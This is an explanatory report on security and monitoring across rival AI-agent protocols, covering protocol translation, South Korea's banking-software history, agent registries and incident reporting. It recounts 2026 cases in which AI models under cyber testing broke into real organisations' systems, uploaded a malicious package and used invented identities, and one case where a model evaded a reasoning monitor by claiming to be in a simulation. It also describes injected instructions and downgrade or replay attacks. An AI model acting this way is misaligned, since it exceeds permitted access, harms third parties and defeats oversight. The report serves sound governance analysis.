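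Attackers may also choose the weakest protocol available. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) compares MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora, which differ in whom they trust and how they verify that trust. An attacker could persuade two agents to fall back on the weaker protocol, or take a message that was valid in one protocol and replay it in another. The paper recommends that every translator between protocols at least preserve identity, capabilities and the source of each message. That list should probably also include stop orders.

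Agents that use the same protocol can still differ in how well they are protected. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) tested IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, now part of A2A, and found that security varied between installations because developers could configure so much of it. A gateway would have to check each partner's settings as well as its protocol.

### When one protocol changes its own format

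A2A's move to version 1.0 created a translation problem between versions of the same protocol. The state of a task in progress changed from "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING". The new version also drops the "kind" tag that labelled the parts of older messages. According to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, the command to cancel a task changed from "tasks/cancel" to "CancelTask".

A large company cannot update all its agents on the same day. The Agentic AI Foundation's migration guide, *A2A v1.0*, warns that while old and new versions are both in use, old software will read new messages and new software will read old ones. Suppose a traveller's assistant still uses the old format and sends "tasks/cancel" to a hotel agent that supports only the new one. The hotel agent does not recognise the command, so it returns an error and keeps working on the booking. If the assistant ignores the error,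 the traveller will think the booking is cancelled.

The software kits reduce this risk. They include a mode for the previous version, 0.3, and the Go kit has an error for versions that an agent does not support. An error is much safer than a misreading because the assistant can alert the traveller. But the kits reached version 1.0 at different times, and the JavaScript kit did so on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification was final. *A2A Protocol*, a customer guide from the AI company Vectara, describes version 0.3 addresses, so the old format is probably still in use.

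There are no public reports of a missed stop order during the change. The episode matters mainly as a warning about gateways between protocols. A2A's maintainers controlled both formats, published the differences and wrote the conversion software themselves, whereas the developers of a gateway between A2A and AIP would have to track changes by two groups of maintainers, neither of which has to tell the other what it plans to change.

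### South Korea's national cipher

A separate national security system can cause problems for a long time, as it did in South Korea. In the 1990s, American export limits restricted browsers sold abroad to encryption keys of 40 and later 56 bits. In 1998 a South Korean government agency developed SEED, a cipher with 128-bit keys. Kim, Huh and Anderson (2011), in *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea*, explain that no standard browser supported SEED, so banks gave their customers a plug-in. The plug-ins used ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that lets a web page run a program on the user's computer, and worked only in Internet Explorer.

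*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Yun, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) traces the legal basis for these rules to a 1999 law on digital signatures. In 2002 the government required customers to use state-accredited certificates for online banking and shopping. In 2006, after thieves had used a program that records keystrokes to rob a bank customer, regulators also required security programs on customers' computers. By then the United States had relaxed its export rules, so the original reason for SEED no longer applied.

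The system offered less protection than it seemed to. Customers needed a private key to sign their transactions, but in a 2008 government survey only 1.8% of 849 people kept it on a secure device such as a smart card. The others relied on a password. Two hackers recorded victims' passwords and stole 450 million won, about $386,000, from 86 accounts. Kim and colleagues concluded that the compulsory software was at best a modest improvement, and that it cut users off from advances in other browsers. In their survey, 70% of the 80 people who had used both Korean and foreign online banking preferred the foreign service, though a later sample suggests that such people were younger and better educated than most.

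Repeal took a decade and was only partly effective:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| July 2010 | The financial regulator allowed other software for online banking and shopping, according to *S.Korea ends Microsoft's online shopping monopoly* (2010) |
| About two years later | Officials had a procedure for approving alternatives but had not approved any, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *I'm from the Government and I'm here to help* |
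| 2015 | The government ended the legal duty to use accredited certificates and install security programs |
| December 2020 | Accredited certificates lost their special legal status |

Banks and card companies kept requiring customers to install software after the law changed. Choi (2015) reported in *Card firms to scrap ActiveX for convenience* that card companies were replacing ActiveX with another program that customers had to install. Yun and colleagues found that 13 of the 17 leading banks still described such software as mandatory, though two of the 13 let customers log in without it. They also counted an average of nine of these programs on the computers of 48 volunteers, many of them out of date.

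Yun and colleagues discovered 19 vulnerabilities in the compulsory programs, which the developers have since fixed. In one case, an attacker could use a program meant to stop keystroke recording to record keystrokes. In 2023 North Korean hackers exploited flaws in this kind of software to break into 61 institutions. Kaspersky, a security company, later found another North Korean campaign against at least six South Korean organisations. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers exploited Cross EX, a program that helps the compulsory software run in browsers.

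The attacks targeted the software around SEED, not the cipher. Some of the harm came from the 2006 rule on security programs, which South Korea could have adopted without a national cipher. For agents, the case is therefore less relevant to whether China should have its own identity codes than to how it enforces them. If the regulator required every company to install one approved program, a flaw in that program would expose all of them. Kim and colleagues recommend that regulators set the required outcome, such as protecting customers from losses, and leave the technical method to industry.

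### The case against one universal protocol

South Korea's banking system used a standard that was separate from those abroad but universal within the country. Among the people Yun and colleagues surveyed, 97% of bank customers had installed the compulsory software, so one flaw could affect almost everybody. A universal agent protocol could have the same weakness on a much larger scale. The 11 flaws in A2A are in the specification, so every agent that follows it without extra protections has them. If half the world's agents used a protocol that protected conversation numbers, an attack on those numbers would affect only the other half.

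Separation confined the damage in South Korea's case. A bank customer in Britain had no reason to install Cross EX, so attackers could not use its flaws against that customer. Separation could also slow the spread of bad behaviour between agents. Hidden instructions in a hotel listing might pass from one A2A agent to the next, but they could not reach an agent using the Chinese series of standards if nothing connected the two systems.

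Someone will usually connect agents that use different protocols, because businesses such as hotels want foreign customers. In Zheng and Zhang's models, malicious text crossed a bridge from one protocol to another and gave agents on the receiving side more power than anybody had granted them. Connecting the protocols gives up some of the benefit of separation and adds the risks of translation. Separation works best between systems that have little need to communicate, such as the control systems of two countries' power grids, and worst in commerce.

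Rival protocols may also share flaws. In the gateway design by Li and colleagues, agents register with Chinese gateways but still use A2A to talk to each other and MCP to reach outside tools. Such a system would have A2A's problem with conversation numbers unless its developers fixed it. AIP has its own message format and may avoid this flaw, but it is new and fewer outside researchers have examined it.

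The maintainers of a single protocol can repair a flaw once, although the JavaScript delay suggests that developers might still wait months for the repair to reach their software. With five protocols, five groups would have to find and fix their own flaws, and every gateway would also need updating.

Neither side has strong evidence from deployed agents. The case for a common protocol rests on mathematical models of gateways and on South Korea's long isolation, while the case for diversity rests on an analysis of one specification and on attacks against banking software. No experiment appears to have given some groups of agents one protocol and others several, then compared how far an attack or a missed stop order spreads.

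It is probably better for protocols to share a few controls and differ elsewhere. A2A and AIP could agree on how to identify the original user, limit spending and confirm that a task has stopped, while keeping their own ways of describing a hotel room. A flaw in the shared part would still spread everywhere, but a small set of rules is much easier to check. Lotfi and colleagues checked models of three repairs they proposed, covering conversation numbers, chains of delegation and claims about skills. In each model, the attack succeeded under A2A's current rules and failed with the repair. They have not yet tested whether the repairs would break existing A2A software.

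## Who could monitor agents across rival systems?

Nobody can reliably follow an AI agent from one protocol into another today. The company that runs an agent sees most of what it does, a gateway handles the messages that pass through it, and a registry records who registered the agent. Different organizations hold these records, often in different countries, and a change of protocol can remove the number that would connect them. When AI models under test broke into real companies' systems in 2026, investigators identified them from old logs and stolen passwords, which took between nine days and about seven months. China and the West could probably agree on a way to report such incidents, but accepting each other's identity codes would be much harder.

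### What an investigator needs

Suppose a hotel in Hangzhou receives 40 bookings in one evening, all from the same agent, and none of the guests exist. The manager needs to identify the agent and trace it to the company responsible for it. Without a record of what the agent did, that company can't confirm or deny that the agent sent the bookings. The manager also needs somewhere to report the agent, because it may be doing the same to other hotels.

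Alan Chan, an AI governance researcher, developed the main proposals with various co-authors. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggested identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier might show only that an AI agent is involved, or it might be unique to one agent and link an action to the agent's user, its developer and the company that deployed it. It could also come with further information in an "agent card", a name A2A later adopted.

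*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), also by Chan and others, proposed giving IDs to single instances of an AI system, such as one chat session, much as an aircraft's registration identifies one plane and not just the model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan, Seth Lazar and others, then treated IDs and incident reports as infrastructure that many companies would share. It explains that an ordinary login, usually an OAuth token, is not enough because it can't connect an agent's actions at one company with its actions at another, or a sub-agent with the agent that created it. An agent could therefore split a fraud among five sub-agents, each of which looked harmless to the company it dealt with.

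By 2026 companies and governments had built several of these pieces separately. China's registration providers issue identity codes, and A2A has signed cards. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging the full chain of agents in a task, including the messages they pass on and their intermediate results, and notes that AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, requires this. It also recommends deciding in advance which role or company is accountable, instead of looking for a single culprit afterwards. But each certified company still keeps its own log in its own format, and no identifier reliably stays with a request as it passes between companies.

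### How investigators traced agents in 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected a break-in to its own systems in July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an automated detection system flagged the intrusion. From a log of more than 17,000 events, staff could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible, but they did not know which model the agent used.

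The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing its models' hacking skills. According to OpenAI's technical report, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an alert flagged odd activity on OpenAI's own network, and at first nobody connected the two events. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left in an account on a third company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials, and its own investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The discovery came nine days after the first break-in, and OpenAI accepts that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

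OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which Anthropic started on 23 July. By the next day staff had found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions. In one case a model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but the removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic.

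That search missed a fourth case, from January, because it had left some transcripts out. Anthropic discovered the case in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Much less is public about Google and Meta. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during tests run by a firm called Irregular. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of this at the end of July. Google confirmed it publicly only in September, after a newspaper report. A Google vice-president explained the silence by saying that "the model acted appropriately" because it took no data (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August,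 according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. Neither company appears to have said who first noticed the intrusions.

The fastest discovery was at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where agents under test tried and failed to get malicious code into an open-source project. The activity began on 25 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. The project's maintainer had already refused the code out of suspicion. But the agent was using invented identities, so the maintainer could hardly have known whom to complain to, and AISI had to approach GitHub, which hosted the project.

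No agent identifier helped in any of the cases whose details are public. A registry would probably not have changed that, since an agent that breaks in with somebody else's password has no reason to show its own ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that a service dealing only with agents can demand an ID, but that this is harder for a service that also deals with people and ordinary software. Hugging Face and PyPI serve all three. IDs are therefore more useful for agents that behave like customers, such as the one making false bookings in Hangzhou. Tracing an intruder depends on logs and on people at different companies talking to each other. OpenAI and Hugging Face were on good terms, but Hugging Face would be less likely to have such a relationship with a laboratory in a rival country.

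### What each observer can see

Suppose instead that the Hangzhou hotel's agent takes deposits from 60 foreign travellers and then cancels their rooms. The travellers' assistants come from twenty companies, so each company sees three cases on average and could easily take them for ordinary mistakes. If all the bookings went through one gateway, its operator could see all 60. The Chinese registration provider would see none of them, but it could identify who registered the agent and suspend the agent's identity.

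| Observer | What it can see | What it misses | What a change of protocol hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company running the agent | Instructions, tool calls and usually the model's written reasoning | Events inside other companies' systems | The agents on the far side of a gateway |
| Platform or gateway | Messages from many companies' agents | The agents' reasoning, and anything sent by another route | The original sender, if the request has already crossed another gateway |
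| State-supervised registry | Who registered each agent, and possibly each check of its credentials | The content of messages, and agents without a code | Every agent that relies on a gateway's code |

The company running the agent has by far the best view, but the 2026 cases show that this is little guarantee of spotting problems. Anthropic had the transcript of the January case for about seven months before anyone noticed what it contained. Automated monitors help, but they can be fooled. A new type that Anthropic tried, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the PyPI case because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which watch and block actions, did catch this behaviour.

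The company may also prefer to say nothing, which is why outside evaluators matter. Their access used to be limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it removed nothing. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's and would publish its results. This is a large improvement, but it covers only one company's records. A Chinese regulator might also trust an American evaluator as little as an American company would trust a Chinese one.

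Gateways are better placed to notice patterns, as with the 60 deposits, but they are also where attempts to trace an agent most often fail. Suppose the 40 false bookings reached the hotel through a gateway, so the hotel has only the gateway's code. The hotel asks the Chinese registration provider, which names the booking company that runs the gateway. The booking company then names the assistant's maker, in London. If the provider and the booking company each take two weeks to answer, the hotel's question reaches London on day 28. A maker that deletes its logs after three weeks would have no record left to check. If the gateway had passed on the assistant's own identifier, the hotel could have written to London on the first day.

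### Registers and surveillance

A register that helps to find the maker of a fraudulent agent also helps to find the owner of a harmless one. A personal AI assistant may book a clinic appointment, order books and write to a lawyer. If a central service checks the assistant's credential each time, the service's operator can list whom it dealt with, and when, without reading any messages. At 30 contacts a day, the list would grow by about 11,000 entries a year. The operator could also use its power to suspend a dishonest hotel's agent to suspend a journalist's assistant.

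These worries apply especially to China, where the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology says that matching codes one-to-one with agents guarantees traceability "from the outset". They also apply elsewhere. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that IDs could let attackers single out particular agents and their users, and a central register would be an obvious target for spies, as critics said of the Clipper chip's key database.

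The reply is that without some register, an agent's victims have nobody to write to. Most countries already have such a register for cars. Anyone can read a number plate, but only certain people may look up the owner. An agent's identification code could lead to the company that runs the agent, and that company could keep the user's name and release it only under a court order. The Hangzhou manager doesn't need the name of the person in London to get the false bookings stopped.

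This answers the objection fairly well in countries where courts refuse some government requests, but poorly where they rarely do, because the company would have to hand over the name. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls for IDs that distinguish identical copies of an agent. These would be useful after an accident, but a permanent number for each person's copy would make that person very easy to track. A possible compromise is a number that changes with every task and that only the company can link to earlier ones.

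The 2026 cases also weaken the argument for registering every agent, because the worst intruders would not have shown a code and the register would mostly have recorded agents that caused no trouble. Compulsory codes are much easier to justify for agents that businesses run, which take money and sign contracts, than for personal assistants. China's regulator has not said whether its planned mandate will make that distinction.

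### When browsers stopped trusting China's registry

A registry's codes are useful abroad only if foreigners trust whoever issues them. Web browsers have handled this problem for years by each keeping a list of trusted issuers and accepting a website's certificate if one of them has vouched for it. In early 2015 those lists included the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the state body that runs the .cn domain.

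CNNIC gave an Egyptian company, MCS Holdings, an intermediate certificate that let MCS issue certificates browsers would accept for almost any website. On 20 March 2015 Google learned that MCS had issued certificates for several Google domains. MCS had put its key into a network device that could intercept encrypted traffic by posing as the sites people were trying to visit. CNNIC explained that MCS was supposed to issue certificates only for domains it had registered.

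On 1 April Google announced that its products would stop recognising CNNIC as an issuer, with a limited grace period for existing certificates. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, decided to reject any CNNIC certificate issued from that date. CNNIC called Google's decision "unacceptable and unintelligible". Microsoft withdrew trust only from the intermediate certificate. Google did not accuse CNNIC of spying, and it believed that nobody had used the false certificates outside MCS's test network. Google invited CNNIC to reapply once it was recording all its certificates in public logs, where anybody could look for false ones.

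Google began phasing out trust in Symantec, a large American issuer, in 2017, so CNNIC's nationality does not by itself explain the decision. But Google treated a French government issuer more mildly. After an authority under that issuer produced false certificates for Google's domains in 2013, Google kept trusting the issuer, but only for French domain names. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why Google did not do the same for CNNIC.

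The browser makers settled the matter in under two weeks without needing any government or standards body to agree. The makers of assistants could drop a Chinese identity-code provider in the same way, and Tencent could drop an American one from WeChat. False codes would be harder to detect than false certificates. Google knew which certificates it had ordered for its own domains, but a hotel in Kuala Lumpur would have no way of knowing that a provider in another country had issued a code in its name. Public logs would help with this too, at least for businesses. So would the French solution, under which each country's issuers could vouch only for that country's agents.

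### A minimum common layer

For monitoring, A2A and AIP could limit what they share to an identifier format, rules for recognising each other's issuers, and a way to report incidents. Each of these would require both sides to accept something they dislike.

| Shared element | What China would have to accept | What American and other Western companies would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier format | Foreign agents that identify themselves by a web domain and have no Chinese code | A field in their messages that some governments will use for tracing people |
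| Recognition of issuers | Issuers that its regulator cannot inspect or order to suspend an agent | Codes from providers that answer to the Chinese state |
| Incident reporting | Foreigners learning about failures of Chinese agents | Chinese victims learning about failures of American models |

The identifier format is the easiest part technically. It could be a short label naming the scheme, followed by a Chinese code or a web domain, plus an address for complaints. It would be more important to require gateways to pass on the original identifier unchanged, as they should with a stop order. Booking companies may resist this because the hotel could then see where its customers come from.

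Recognition of issuers is the hardest. It would be more acceptable if it confirmed only, for instance, that a certain company registered the agent and can be reached at a given address. The hotel or the assistant would still decide whether to do business. Each side would also keep the right to drop an issuer, preferably with published reasons and a way to be reinstated, as Google offered CNNIC. Even this may be too much for Beijing, which wants to be able to suspend agents that operate in China. It might insist on a Chinese code for those agents and recognise foreign identifiers only for agents that contact Chinese companies from abroad.

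Incident reporting would do the most good soonest, and it could start without changing any protocol. Irregular was involved in the tests that went wrong at both Anthropic and Google. If somebody had noticed and reported the January case, Irregular might have found the faulty settings before the April and May cases. The closest thing to a shared record at present is the incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its entries carry AI-generated summaries, and two of them appear to describe the same Meta incident. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes changes to the other company's systems.

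Companies would need a clear rule about what to report. Google stayed silent because it judged that its model had behaved well, and any company could reach that conclusion about its own product. A better rule would require a report whenever an agent entered a system without the owner's permission, regardless of what the agent believed or took.

Governments might worry that reports would reveal flaws that attackers could use. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, so Western companies have some reason for caution. But a report doesn't have to describe the flaw. A few credentials, an account and a server name were enough for OpenAI and Hugging Face to recognise that they were investigating the same agents. A company in Hangzhou and one in London could exchange the same sort of details if each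 published a contact address that somebody monitored.
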